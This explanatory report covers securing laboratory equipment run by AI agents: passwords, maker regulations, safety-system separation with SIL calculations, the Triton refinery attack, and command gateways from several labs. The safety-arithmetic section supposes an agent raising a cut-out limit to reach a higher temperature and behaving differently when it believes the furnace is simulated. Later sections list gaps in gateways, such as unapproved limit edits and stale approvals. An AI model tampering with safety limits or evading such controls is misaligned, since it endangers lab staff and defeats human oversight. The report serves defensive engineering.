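The FBI and EPA suggest considering a private mobile network to isolate equipment that uses a modem. Given the intrusion at the Polish heat plant, this makes sense only if somebody checks that devices on the network cannot freely contact each other. A laboratory should not treat the private network as a substitute for a login.

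Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program, settings and firmware. A remote user with the password cannot move this switch. The FBI and EPA recommend checking that the controller has the right program, then leaving the switch in the "run" position except during updates. The switch would not normally block a new temperature target, though, because operators need to send those while the equipment runs.

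Before paying for a device, a laboratory can require the maker to give every unit a different password, provide individual accounts, list all service accounts and commit to supplying security updates until a set date. After the Polish attacks, CISA advised operators to make integrators and suppliers enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

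The terms need to bind the installer as well as the maker. The default account on the protection relays that the attackers damaged in Poland would have switched off automatically if the installers had followed the maker's recommendations. Someone from the laboratory should try the factory password on delivery day, before signing for the equipment.

Purchase terms don't cover instruments the laboratory already owns or receives as gifts. A single research group may also be too small a customer to get such terms.

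### Rules for makers

Rules for makers could spare laboratories much of this work. CISA's 2023 alert asks makers to stop shipping products with a common password and offers three alternatives: a unique setup password for each unit, a setup password that expires after installation and is replaced by a stronger login, or a requirement that someone be physically present for the first setup. For a furnace, requiring physical presence is probably the best of these, since an agent cannot go to the device and press a button. CISA accepts that these approaches will not suit every product, and its advice is voluntary.

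The UK and the EU have binding rules, but they reach laboratories unevenly.

| Measure | What makers must do about passwords | Main date | Does it reach laboratory equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA alert | Nothing; the advice is voluntary | December 2023 | In principle, as advice |
| UK product security regime | Give each unit a unique password or let the user set one | In force since 29 April 2024 | Only consumer products |
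| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Ship products with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | Most duties from 11 December 2027 | Most new networked equipment sold in the EU |

The UK regime under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers connected products sold to consumers. It would apply to a webcam or smart plug that a researcher buys from an ordinary shop, and laboratories use such devices to watch equipment or switch it on and off overnight. It does not cover a furnace controller sold only to businesses and universities.

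The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, whoever buys them. Its essential requirements do not mention factory passwords, but a maker would struggle to argue that one password for every unit is a secure default. The text adopted in 2024 also requires makers to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, starting on 11 September 2026.

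The Act excludes medical and diagnostic devices, which have their own EU laws. A DNA sequencer for diagnosing patients could be exempt while a similar model for research is not. For a tailor-made product, the maker and a business customer can agree to depart from the secure default settings. A laboratory that commissions a custom robot cell should check whether its contract includes such an agreement.

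Timing limits the Act more than its exemptions do. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 do not have to meet the new design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A furnace bought in 2026 could easily stay in use until 2040 with its original login. The Act also applies only to products put on the market, so it does not cover a pump controller that a graduate student builds for the group's own use. Such home-made devices may be among the most common in a self-driving laboratory, and only the student who built one can give it a proper login.

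## Why should safety systems be separate from control systems?

A login controls who may set a furnace's temperature, but it can't stop an agent with a valid account from requesting a temperature that the vessel cannot withstand, or stop the controller from continuing to heat because of a false sensor reading. For those cases, the furnace needs a safety system with its own sensor, logic and way of cutting the power.

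The controller works continuously, so if it breaks, someone usually notices that the experiment has gone wrong. The safety system does nothing until the temperature passes a limit, which may not happen for years. It can break without anyone noticing until somebody tests it or the furnace overheats.

When a safety system acts, it overrides the controller. Safety controllers usually connect to actuators in a way that prevents the normal controls from keeping the process running, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017). On a furnace, for example, an over-temperature cut-out opens the power circuit, so the furnace can't heat even if the controller signals for full power.

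### From a spring to a program

The table ranks common safety devices by how far software can alter them, starting with purely mechanical devices. It includes interlocks, which prevent an action unless a safe condition holds.

| Device | How it works | What software can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure relief valve | Pressure pushes a spring-loaded disc open and vents the vessel | Nothing |
| Over-temperature cut-out with a hand-set dial | Heat bends a metal strip or expands a fluid, which opens the heater's power circuit | Nothing |
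| Emergency stop | A person presses a button, which opens a contact and cuts the power | Nothing if the contact cuts the power itself; everything if the button only sends a message to a computer |
| Door interlock on a robot cell | Opening the door opens a switch, and a relay cuts power to the motors | Nothing if the relay is hard-wired |
| Gas shut-off | A detector senses gas and releases a valve, which a spring closes | The alarm level, if the detector accepts settings over a network |
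| Programmable safety controller | A program compares sensor readings with limits, then cuts power or closes valves | Limits, timing, bypasses and the logic itself |

The devices at the top are the hardest for an agent to defeat but also the least flexible. A programmable safety controller can handle conditions that depend on each other, such as allowing heat only while the stirrer turns and the coolant flows. Most bench equipment doesn't need such a controller, and a laboratory that buys one also gets a program that somebody could change.

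Cutting the power can be dangerous. If one switch stops the heater, the stirrer and the cooling pump, a reaction that produces its own heat may get hotter. A robot gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its flask. IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) therefore requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function and to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. Several reactors venting into the same fume hood at once could be an example.

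The standard also normally requires equipment to stay in its safe state until it is reset. In a laboratory with an agent, a person should have to do the reset at the device. An agent that can reset a cut-out remotely may treat each trip as a temporary fault and restart the heater as soon as it cools.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as refining and chemicals. IEC introduced IEC 61508 in 2000 and updated it in 2010, according to Derbyshire, a safety engineer. IEC 61511 followed in 2003, with a second edition in 2016. The reasoning in both standards applies to any heater that can start a fire, although IEC did not write either one for university laboratories.

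If an ordinary control system is not built to IEC 61511, the owner must keep it separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. When one system carries out both safety functions and other functions, IEC considers them adequately independent only if neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. IEC wrote the part about programming access in 2003, but it also fits an AI agent that writes control code, since such an agent has this kind of access.

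The standard also calls for a manual stop, such as a button, that works independently of the safety system's logic, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. If a failure of a sensor or valve could both create a danger and disable the protection against it, the control and safety systems may share that device only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

Unless a control system is built to the standard, its owner must assume that it reduces risk less than tenfold. The owner must also assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous control failures per hour, or about one every eleven years. A temperature limit in a hotplate's firmware or a student's script therefore can't be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk, however well it has worked so far.

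Safety systems can be credited with more risk reduction than control systems. IEC standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. These levels are unrelated to the security levels in IEC 62443.

| SIL | Average probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
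| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the final element (the valve or switch that stops the equipment). A relay labeled "SIL 2" does not give a furnace SIL 2 protection if the sensor is loose. SIL 4 is so hard to achieve and maintain that the IEC tells owners to consider redesigning the process or adding other protections instead.

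The 2016 edition added a security risk assessment of the safety system, according to Control Global's *Secure the SIS*. AI makes that assessment harder. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial equipment requires, which is a good reason to keep the agent out of the safety system's logic as well as its settings.

### One cut-out in numbers

Suppose the furnace's cut-out develops dangerous faults that nobody detects at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. Staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and repair any fault they find. A fault may appear the day after a test or the day before the next one, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The average probability that the cut-out will fail when needed is therefore:

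2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

A *demand* is an occasion when a safety system has to act. If the furnace overheats once every two years, there are 0.5 demands a year, and the expected rate of hazardous events is 0.5 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.0044 a year. That is about one every 230 years, compared with one every two years without the cut-out. The reduction is about 114-fold, which on this figure alone falls within SIL 2.

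The calculation assumes that the cut-out's faults are independent of the demands on it. This is reasonable for a worn spring, but not for safety logic that the agent can edit. An agent trying to reach a higher temperature has a reason to raise the limit just before heating the furnace, which would remove the protection when it is needed. The figure of 0.0088 covers only hardware faults, so the laboratory should credit the cut-out with no risk reduction, which returns the rate to 0.5 hazardous events a year.

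This is strict, but the laboratory has no way to establish how often the agent would tamper with the limit. The agent would probably not do so every time. If it did so before one demand in 100, the probability of failure would be about 0.019, and the cut-out would still reduce the risk about 50-fold. But to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, staff would have to observe about 300 demands without any tampering. At 0.5 demands a year this would take 600 years, and a new version of the model would restart the count. Simulated demands would be quicker, but an agent may behave differently if it believes the furnace is simulated.

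An agent can also increase the number of demands on the safety system without altering it. If the best yield is close to the temperature limit, an agent looking for it will spend much of its time there and could, for example, trip the cut-out 50 times a year.

Multiplying 50 by 0.0088 gives 0.44 hazardous events a year, which is too high because the formula only applies up to about one demand a year. The furnace would overheat about 25 times in the half-year before the next test, and the formula counts each of these as a separate accident from the same hidden fault. In practice, the first accident would reveal the fault. If staff then repair the cut-out, there cannot be more accidents than faults, so the limit is 2×10⁻⁶ faults an hour × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.018 accidents a year.

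| Situation | Demands a year | Hazardous events a year |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-out | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate cut-out, yearly test | 0.5 | 0.0044 |
| Cut-out whose logic the agent can change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate cut-out, agent working near the limit | 50 | About 0.018 |

The agent that works near the limit makes the furnace about four times as dangerous, even though the cut-out is the same and unaltered. The yearly test barely helps, because a demand on the cut-out nearly always occurs before the next test. When demands are this frequent, the last column of the SIL table is the better measure, and it does not take the test interval into account. A rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour is only SIL 1 on that scale.

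Even 0.018 may be too low, since contacts and springs can wear a little each time they operate. The agent's operating limit should therefore be well below the cut-out's, and command-filtering software should stop most bad requests first. Staff should investigate every trip, because a cut-out that trips every week has become part of the control system.

### When one fault disables both protections

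In a common-cause failure, a single event disables two protections that people thought were independent. For example, a cut-out might use the same temperature sensor as the controller. If that sensor slips out of the reactor, neither device detects that the reactor is overheating.

A shared power supply can have the same effect, and so can a technician who enters the same wrong limit in both devices. IEC asks owners to consider whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. An agent that chooses a laboratory's chemistry could cause this, because it may try a reaction that forms solids in equipment set up for clear liquids.

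A second device adds much less protection when a single fault can disable both. Suppose the furnace has two cut-outs of the kind described above, and staff test both on the same day. If their faults were independent, the average probability that both are broken would be about 0.0001, or 86 times lower than for one cut-out. If one fault in ten affects both, the probability rises to about 0.00096, which is only about nine times lower than for one cut-out. A different type of device with its own sensor would probably add more protection than a second copy of the same one.

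An agent that can write to both the controller and the safety system is a common cause of failure for both. If it is wrong about what a vessel contains, it could choose a dangerous temperature and also raise the limit that would have stopped the heating.

### A refinery's safety system on the network

The best-known attack on a safety system took place in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, each have three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This protects well against a random fault in one processor, but it doesn't prevent intruders from changing the program that all three run.

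The intruders had entered the company's office network by May, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). E&E News, which published the fullest public account in 2019, reports that they came in through a poorly configured firewall and moved from the corporate computers to the plant's operational networks. They should not have been able to reach the safety system from there. Dragos' *TRISIS* notes that the plant had connected it to the operations network against best practice. The intruders gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, according to an account by the security company FireEye in Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*

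Each controller also has a key switch that blocks program changes in the "run" position, which should have stopped the intruders. But staff had left switches in the "program" position while the plant was operating, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers with switches in that position. They installed malicious software now known as Triton. Turning the keys to "run" would have cost nothing and, in Dragos' view, would have made the attack considerably harder.

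On 2 June, Triton accidentally shut down one controller, which halted operations. Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant, took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders remained in the network for two more months.

At 7:43 pm on 4 August, the safety system shut down again. The operators had seen nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory reports that six controllers began a safety shutdown, while E&E News describes two emergency shutdown systems and at least six compromised controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in Triton, and Idaho National Laboratory adds that a comparison between the redundant processors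 had failed. This time, a wider investigation found the intruders.

Nothing was physically damaged, and the refinery resumed operations after ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That looks low for a company with annual sales above $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day, so the figure may cover only part of the loss.

The investigator Julian Gutmanis told a conference that the attack could, at worst, have caused explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, an indictment alleges that the intruders designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested the allegation, but the US government publicly attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

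Dragos is more cautious in assessing the danger, because intruders who control a safety system still need detailed knowledge of the process to cause physical damage, and other protections may stop them. A safety system with poor security can also fail safe, as this one did. But the refinery escaped harm partly because the attackers' code had bugs. Without those bugs, the code might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

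The official advice afterwards was mostly about separation. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), from the US government's industrial security team, relays Schneider's recommendations to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and never leave them in "program" mode. Schneider also advises never connecting the workstation that programs them to any other network, and setting an alarm to alert operators whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position. The FBI later recommended checking the keys regularly and using one-way gateways for data leaving the safety system, and it considers this advice relevant to most brands. Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but older ones were still in use in 2022.

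A laboratory is unlikely to attract attackers this capable. But an agent could change the safety program without malware if the safety controller was on its network, the controller's key was in the "program" position, and the vendor's programming tool was on a PC the agent could use. After an unexplained trip like the one in June, staff should compare the safety program and its limits with a copy stored elsewhere before restarting the equipment.

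### The case for combining control and safety

Despite Triton, many plants connect their control and safety systems closely. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four arrangements. *Air-gapped* systems share nothing, while *interfaced* systems share only a simple data link. *Integrated* systems keep separate controllers but share a network and sometimes the workstation used to program them. *Common* systems run control and safety in the same controller. In 2017, *integrated* systems were becoming more popular and *common* systems were still rare.

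Combining safety and control systems can save money because they can share wiring, support and operator screens. Dragos notes that they can also exchange sensor data.

Shared data also improves diagnostics. If the controller's thermometer and the cut-out's thermometer disagree, one of them is probably wrong. Suppose this comparison immediately exposed nine in ten of the cut-out's hidden faults. The rate of undetected faults would fall from 2×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the average probability of failure from 0.0088 to about 0.0009. Without the comparison, staff would have to test the cut-out about every five weeks to get the same result.

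Supporters also expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have only one set of tools to learn. Siemens' *Managing Your Risk* argues that physical separation is inefficient and encourages workarounds. Siemens has a commercial interest because it sells industrial control equipment, but the researcher who fits a second network card to copy furnace data is using such a workaround. Combined products can also receive more scrutiny. The 61508 Association says that using equipment from different vendors gives some assurance that common causes of failure are covered, even if no one addresses them directly. The maker of a combined product has to address them explicitly, and an outside body certifies the result.

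A laboratory can still get the diagnostic benefit without full integration. The safety system can send its readings over a one-way link to a computer that compares them with the controller's.

Certification also covers the product, not how its owner uses it. *Getting to the HART of the Matter*, an evaluation of safety instruments in the oil and gas industry, compared two ways of managing changes to the instruments' settings. It found that routing the changes through the safety system gave better protection only when the owner used that system's security controls. A 2020 project by the same industry consortium found signs of a "pervasive industry-wide security problem in safety systems", according to ISA's *Building a Resilient World*.

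The 61508 Association accepts that security risks grow as control and safety systems become more integrated. A common system puts control and safety in one network zone and may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. The same team may design and maintain both, so one person's misunderstanding can affect both.

A plant with stable equipment and experienced engineers may be able to manage these risks. A self-driving laboratory is less able to because it changes its control software much more often, and each change to a combined system could stop the safety functions from working. With a separate cut-out, researchers can rewrite the control script every day without affecting it. The case for separation is even stronger when an agent writes some of those scripts.

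If a laboratory's safety controller must be networked, a firewall can let other computers read its data but not change its settings. Dragos describes this arrangement, with the programming workstation on the protected side of the firewall. Engineers have to go to that workstation to change the safety program, which usually means walking across the room in a laboratory, though it may be a nuisance in a refinery. If the laboratory only needs to get data out, a one-way link is even better.

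### What a small laboratory can afford

Few research groups need the kind of safety controller used in refineries, or could buy and maintain one. Simple devices that do not run software can provide most of the protection, and groups can install them first on the equipment that could do the most harm while nobody is in the room.

For an unattended furnace or hotplate, separation means a cut-out with its own sensor, a hand-set limit and a manual reset. Many heaters have what the vendor calls an over-temperature limit. The laboratory should check whether it has a separate sensor and switch, because a limit inside the controller's firmware is credited with less than a tenfold reduction in risk. A smart plug is not a substitute, since an agent with access to it may be able to turn it back on.

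Every closed vessel that an agent can heat needs a relief valve or a bursting disc (a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure). A competent engineer should size it for the worst reaction the agent might choose, not only the reactions people have planned. Gas lines need a valve that a spring closes when the power fails. A robot cell needs a door interlock that cuts power to the motors and an emergency stop that people can reach from outside. Staff must test both regularly. None of these stops should switch off the ventilation or any cooling that a reaction still needs.

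A student could build a cut-out from a cheap circuit board and a relay, which would be better than nothing. But if the same student also wrote the control script, one misunderstanding could affect both. A ready-made device from another supplier is usually worth the extra money, and an electrician should wire it to the furnace.

Some experiments, such as flash Joule heating, are too fast for any of these devices, so the laboratory has to limit the energy stored in the equipment. It should also use a smaller reactor or weaker heater wherever one would serve the experiment just as well.

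If a hazard depends on several conditions at once, the group may need a programmable safety controller. It should then pay a specialist to design the system, or share a specialist with other groups through the university. A named person should keep the key, and the laptop that programs the controller should stay off every other network.

People can defeat these devices more easily than an agent can, and they have a reason to when the devices shut equipment down unnecessarily. IEC requires designers to specify how many of these false trips are acceptable, and a laboratory can reduce them by leaving a gap between the agent's limit and the cut-out's. For example, the agent might be allowed to heat a vessel to 110 °C, with the cut-out set to act at 125 °C and the vessel able to withstand 150 °C. Researchers may also bypass a door interlock while setting up a robot and forget to restore it. A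 bypass that needs a key and sounds an alarm while active makes this much less likely.

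## How can an agent run experiments without commanding equipment directly?

The agent requests an experiment from a command gateway, separate software that approves or rejects the request and runs approved experiments on the furnace. The agent cannot send messages to the furnace directly. The gateway can reject a bad command before any heating starts, whereas a cut-out acts only after the command has reached the furnace and the temperature has risen.

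### The path of a request

Suppose an agent wants to heat a vessel in a campaign with an approved maximum of 110 °C.

1. The agent fills in a form that names the instrument, the sample, the method and the temperature. It cannot attach code or raw instrument messages.
2. The gateway identifies the agent, the researcher it works for and the campaign.
3. The gateway looks for the method on an allow-list, which names everything it permits, and refuses any other method.
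4. It compares the temperature with the operating limits, so it would refuse 140 °C.
5. It checks whether the instrument is free and ready.
6. If the request needs approval, the gateway waits for a person and treats silence as a refusal.
7. An instrument service, which runs on or near the instrument PC, turns the approved request into instrument messages.
8. The gateway logs the request, the checks, the approval and the result where the agent cannot edit them.

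A person may take hours to answer, so the gateway should check the instrument again just before the run. The instrument service should also hold the instrument's password, so that the agent never receives it and cannot misuse it. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), Du, Yin and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, recommend keeping credentials in the service that needs them.

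The instrument service also has to confirm that each command was carried out, because a machine's software may report only that it accepted the command. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Zhejiang University that wrote recipes for a coating machine. The machine's software replied as soon as it accepted a command. It accepted one badly formed command and then discarded it, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. Treating a power supply as off when it was on would be more dangerous. The software also replied immediately to an abort command, although the shutdown took about 30 seconds.

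If the connection drops partway through a command, the caller cannot tell whether the command ran. The link that Penkov and colleagues built repeats only requests to read data after it reconnects. A gateway should do the same, since repeating "add 5 millilitres" could double the dose.

### The Toronto system

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto, is the most detailed public account of such a gateway. The chemists connected an agent to an instrument that separates the components of a liquid sample and measures the mass of their molecules. They tested six oxidants at four strengths each to find which combination produced the most of a particular dye. With four controls, this made 28 samples, each in its own well on a plastic plate.

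The agent proposed the set of reactions, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the plate by hand. The agent then drafted limits for the campaign based on the researcher's requirements. The researcher approved them once, on a card showing the objective, the permitted wells, the method and the maximum number of injections (each injection is one measurement of one sample). The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could run anything.

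Each request passed through four checks:

- The agent's own service, on the laboratory server, checked the request against the campaign limits and the approved method. It also checked that the researcher had enabled the agent and that the emergency stop was off.
- The record-keeping service confirmed that the sample existed and that the researcher had access to the project, then created a record of the measurement.
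- The device service, on the instrument PC, claimed the instrument for this job. It also checked its own list of approved methods, the space in the queue and the state of the instrument.
- After submission, the software immediately read the job's status to catch any run that had failed to start.

The campaign used 20 injections. Counting earlier measurements, 26 of the 28 wells gave usable data, and potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

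The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher had not enabled the agent | 1 | Agent's service |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's service |
| Agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent's service |
| Well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's service |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
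| Instrument queue was full | 1 | Device service |

The agent responded sensibly to these refusals. When the switch was off, for example, it posted its request for the researcher to review. But all 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The long unattended period therefore shows that the agent could work within its limits, but not that the checks would have caught a violation. The agent also never submitted an unapproved method, so the allow-list's ability to refuse one was not tested.

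The stakes were also low because the agent chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat, but did not prepare any reactions. The researcher asked for every well, so the agent did not choose which ones to skip. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical, meaning the software controls which actions reach the instrument but does not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

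Nobody used the system's emergency stop during the physical campaign. It is a software control that blocks new jobs and stops waking the agent, but lets a running injection finish. This is acceptable for a seven-minute measurement, but a furnace could keep heating for hours, so it needs a stop that cuts the power.

### A limit changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval process. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of the design.

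The change did no harm and turned out to be unnecessary, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the software enforces whatever number is in the record, so any person or program that can write to the record can raise the limit without approval. This would be a serious flaw if the number were a furnace temperature.

The obvious fix is an amendment form that is quicker to use than editing the record. The gateway could also detect unapproved edits by storing a hash of the limits at approval and stopping the campaign if the current limits no longer match it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and PUDA, a laboratory control system from Singapore, can compute one for a project's data. The agent must not have write access to the location where the gateway stores the hash.

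The agent's service checks the injection limit and the list of permitted wells, while the device service is responsible for methods, the queue and the state of the instrument. A program that reached the device service by another route might therefore bypass the injection limit. Such a gap would matter more on dangerous equipment, so a furnace's temperature limit should be checked in the last service before the furnace, even if an earlier service also checks it.

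The agent also ran 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign. The switch that enables the agent permits such runs, so more than a third of its 31 injections were not subject to any campaign limit. These runs are convenient for trying out a method, but test runs on a furnace can also start fires, so they need the same temperature limit as the campaign.

Tight limits on injections may hinder an agent less than researchers expect. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns, and the agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed at least eight injections. In the one campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only on its 21st injection. These results come from a single plate on which one well was clearly the best, but they suggest starting with a low limit and raising it with proper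 approval.

### Who writes the instrument's commands?

The Toronto agent picks samples for a fixed method. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a system of the same name that gives an agent more freedom. Each instrument has a driver, a program that translates general requests into the device's own language. Engineers write and review the driver, which offers the agent a short list of commands, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent can arrange these commands into its own procedures.

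Before sending a command, PUDA checks that the command exists, that its inputs are complete and of the right type, and that the values are within the allowed range. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments, but a person must review the new version before anyone uses it. The agent may not rewrite a driver during a run, because an agent that kept hitting a temperature limit could then edit the limit.

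PUDA's flexibility makes approval harder. A reviewer can approve each command and still miss a dangerous sequence, such as closing a valve and then heating the vessel behind it. Ren and colleagues leave safety to range checks in the driver, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. They do not claim that PUDA certifies chemical safety or makes every possible command safe.

Du and colleagues prefer broader commands for routine work. An agent that needs an image should request one at a location, and tested code should then move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in the right order. This gives the agent fewer ways to combine steps badly, but engineers have to write a new routine whenever an experiment requires one. For hazardous equipment, the reduced risk probably justifies the extra work.

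PUDA's agents work through a command line. An agent with general access to a command line can also run other programs, so the laboratory has to restrict the computer as well as the driver. Du and colleagues recommend an account with few privileges and access only to the files and network services the task needs.

Some hardware should not be available to the agent at all. Penkov's coating machine has three levels of permission: reading, running recipes and manual control. The control software checks the agent's level at every command. Even the highest level gives no control over the vacuum system, because the workstation can read that system's state but cannot command it.

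*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at a Duke University physics laboratory, where an agent writes control programs for an experiment on trapped ions. Every call needs an authorisation tied to its exact contents. Software issues the authorisation for routine work after a simulated run, and a person issues it for sensitive operations.

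The filter at Duke always refuses scripts that operate a gas valve and its high-voltage line, but this works only if the filter recognises the request. The agent has no interface to an oven that supplies atoms to the experiment, so it cannot operate the oven even if the filter is wrong.

The Duke system has a flaw like Toronto's. To save time, the filter stores scripts it has approved and lets identical copies run again. If someone later tightens a limit, the old approvals remain valid until an operator cancels them by hand. In both laboratories, an approval stayed valid after a change to the limits that the person or software had checked. A gateway should cancel an approval automatically whenever one of those limits changes.

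### Write access at particle accelerators

Accelerators separate reading from writing more strictly. Reading a value from a magnet's power supply is usually harmless, but writing a new value may disturb the beam for every experiment in the building. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) describe agent software with separate modes for reading and writing. They used it in the control room of the Advanced Light Source in California, which supplies beams to more than 40 experimental stations.

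Osprey writes a complete plan before it acts, and an operator can edit or reject any step. Every step that controls the machine needs human approval. In one test, an operator asked Osprey in ordinary language to study how moving certain magnets affected the beam. Osprey found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, which are named values that software can read or set. It then wrote a script and moved the magnets through 30 positions in both directions.

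The Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey, on a machine with a few million channels. According to Du and colleagues, most of this work is read-only. Osprey checks each write against a list of permitted channels and each channel's limit. For now, the facility allows writes only in well-defined measurements, such as a magnet scan in which the agent selects the settings and an existing routine carries out the scan.

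Osprey does not yet determine which agent goes first when two try to control the same equipment. This has not caused problems at the Advanced Photon Source because few agents there have write access. A laboratory with several agents would need a lock that gives one of them exclusive control.

BAIT, a tool server that several of the facility's experimental stations could share, sends experiments and setting changes through one queue. While an experiment is running, the queue blocks any other change. This lock helps only if everyone uses the queue, because it cannot detect a person or program that moves a motor by another route. Du and colleagues therefore suggest placing the lock as close to the hardware as possible.

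They similarly propose a gateway inside the control system that is read-only by default and permits writes only to the channels a task needs. Changing the agent's software could not remove this restriction. A chemistry laboratory could start by letting an agent read every thermometer but set only one heater.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) mainly addresses a different problem, the time it takes to connect instruments. It is a shared specification for drivers, which Anthropic opened in preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. Every device with an MHS driver accepts simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write a new one. Each device also provides a description of itself in a standard format so that agents can find it over a network.

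The driver can hold information that the device's software lacks, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users type this in themselves or provide it by answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file covering what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced. If a user gives the wrong limit for a vessel, the file will probably be wrong too, so a second person should check the entries for anything that heats or moves.

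An agent can also combine commands into code files, which run without the agent reasoning about each step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

Fixed scripts have a safety advantage because people can read and test them before use. But a script may run faster than the agent or a person can react. If the agent can edit a script after a person approves it, the script that runs may differ from the one approved, so the gateway should keep its own copy of the approved version and run only that copy.

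The early results measure speed and reliability, not how well the drivers block unsafe commands. Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster, using equipment spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restored a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

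When samples foamed and caused errors at another partner, the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the cause was physical and not a software bug. An agent that makes this mistake with a heater might keep resending the command when it should stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

Little is public about how MHS controls access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of authentication, permissions for different roles, network isolation, protection against driver tampering, or audit logs. The announcement also does not explain where the software enforces the declared limits or who can change them. These features may exist in the preview, but a laboratory should ask to see them before connecting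 a furnace.

Anthropic is still working on safety evaluations with its partners and on a plan for physical safety that includes stronger safeguards against misuse. It intends to publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source. For now, a laboratory could use an MHS driver as the instrument service and put its own gateway in front of it.

### Easy connection or few routes?

Researchers have good reasons to want equipment that agents can find and use immediately. Anthropic says MHS cuts integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Without this, a small group that cannot afford a specialist may have no automation. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Jonah Cool, who leads the company's science partnerships, as saying Anthropic wants to "avoid vendor lock-in for scientists".

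Standard connections can also improve safety. A shared driver lets researchers set and review a limit in one place, whereas the Hein Lab's checks are scattered through its scripts. The agent can get current information from the device too. Penkov's coating machine, for example, supplies its own reference guide, so the agent does not depend on an old manual.

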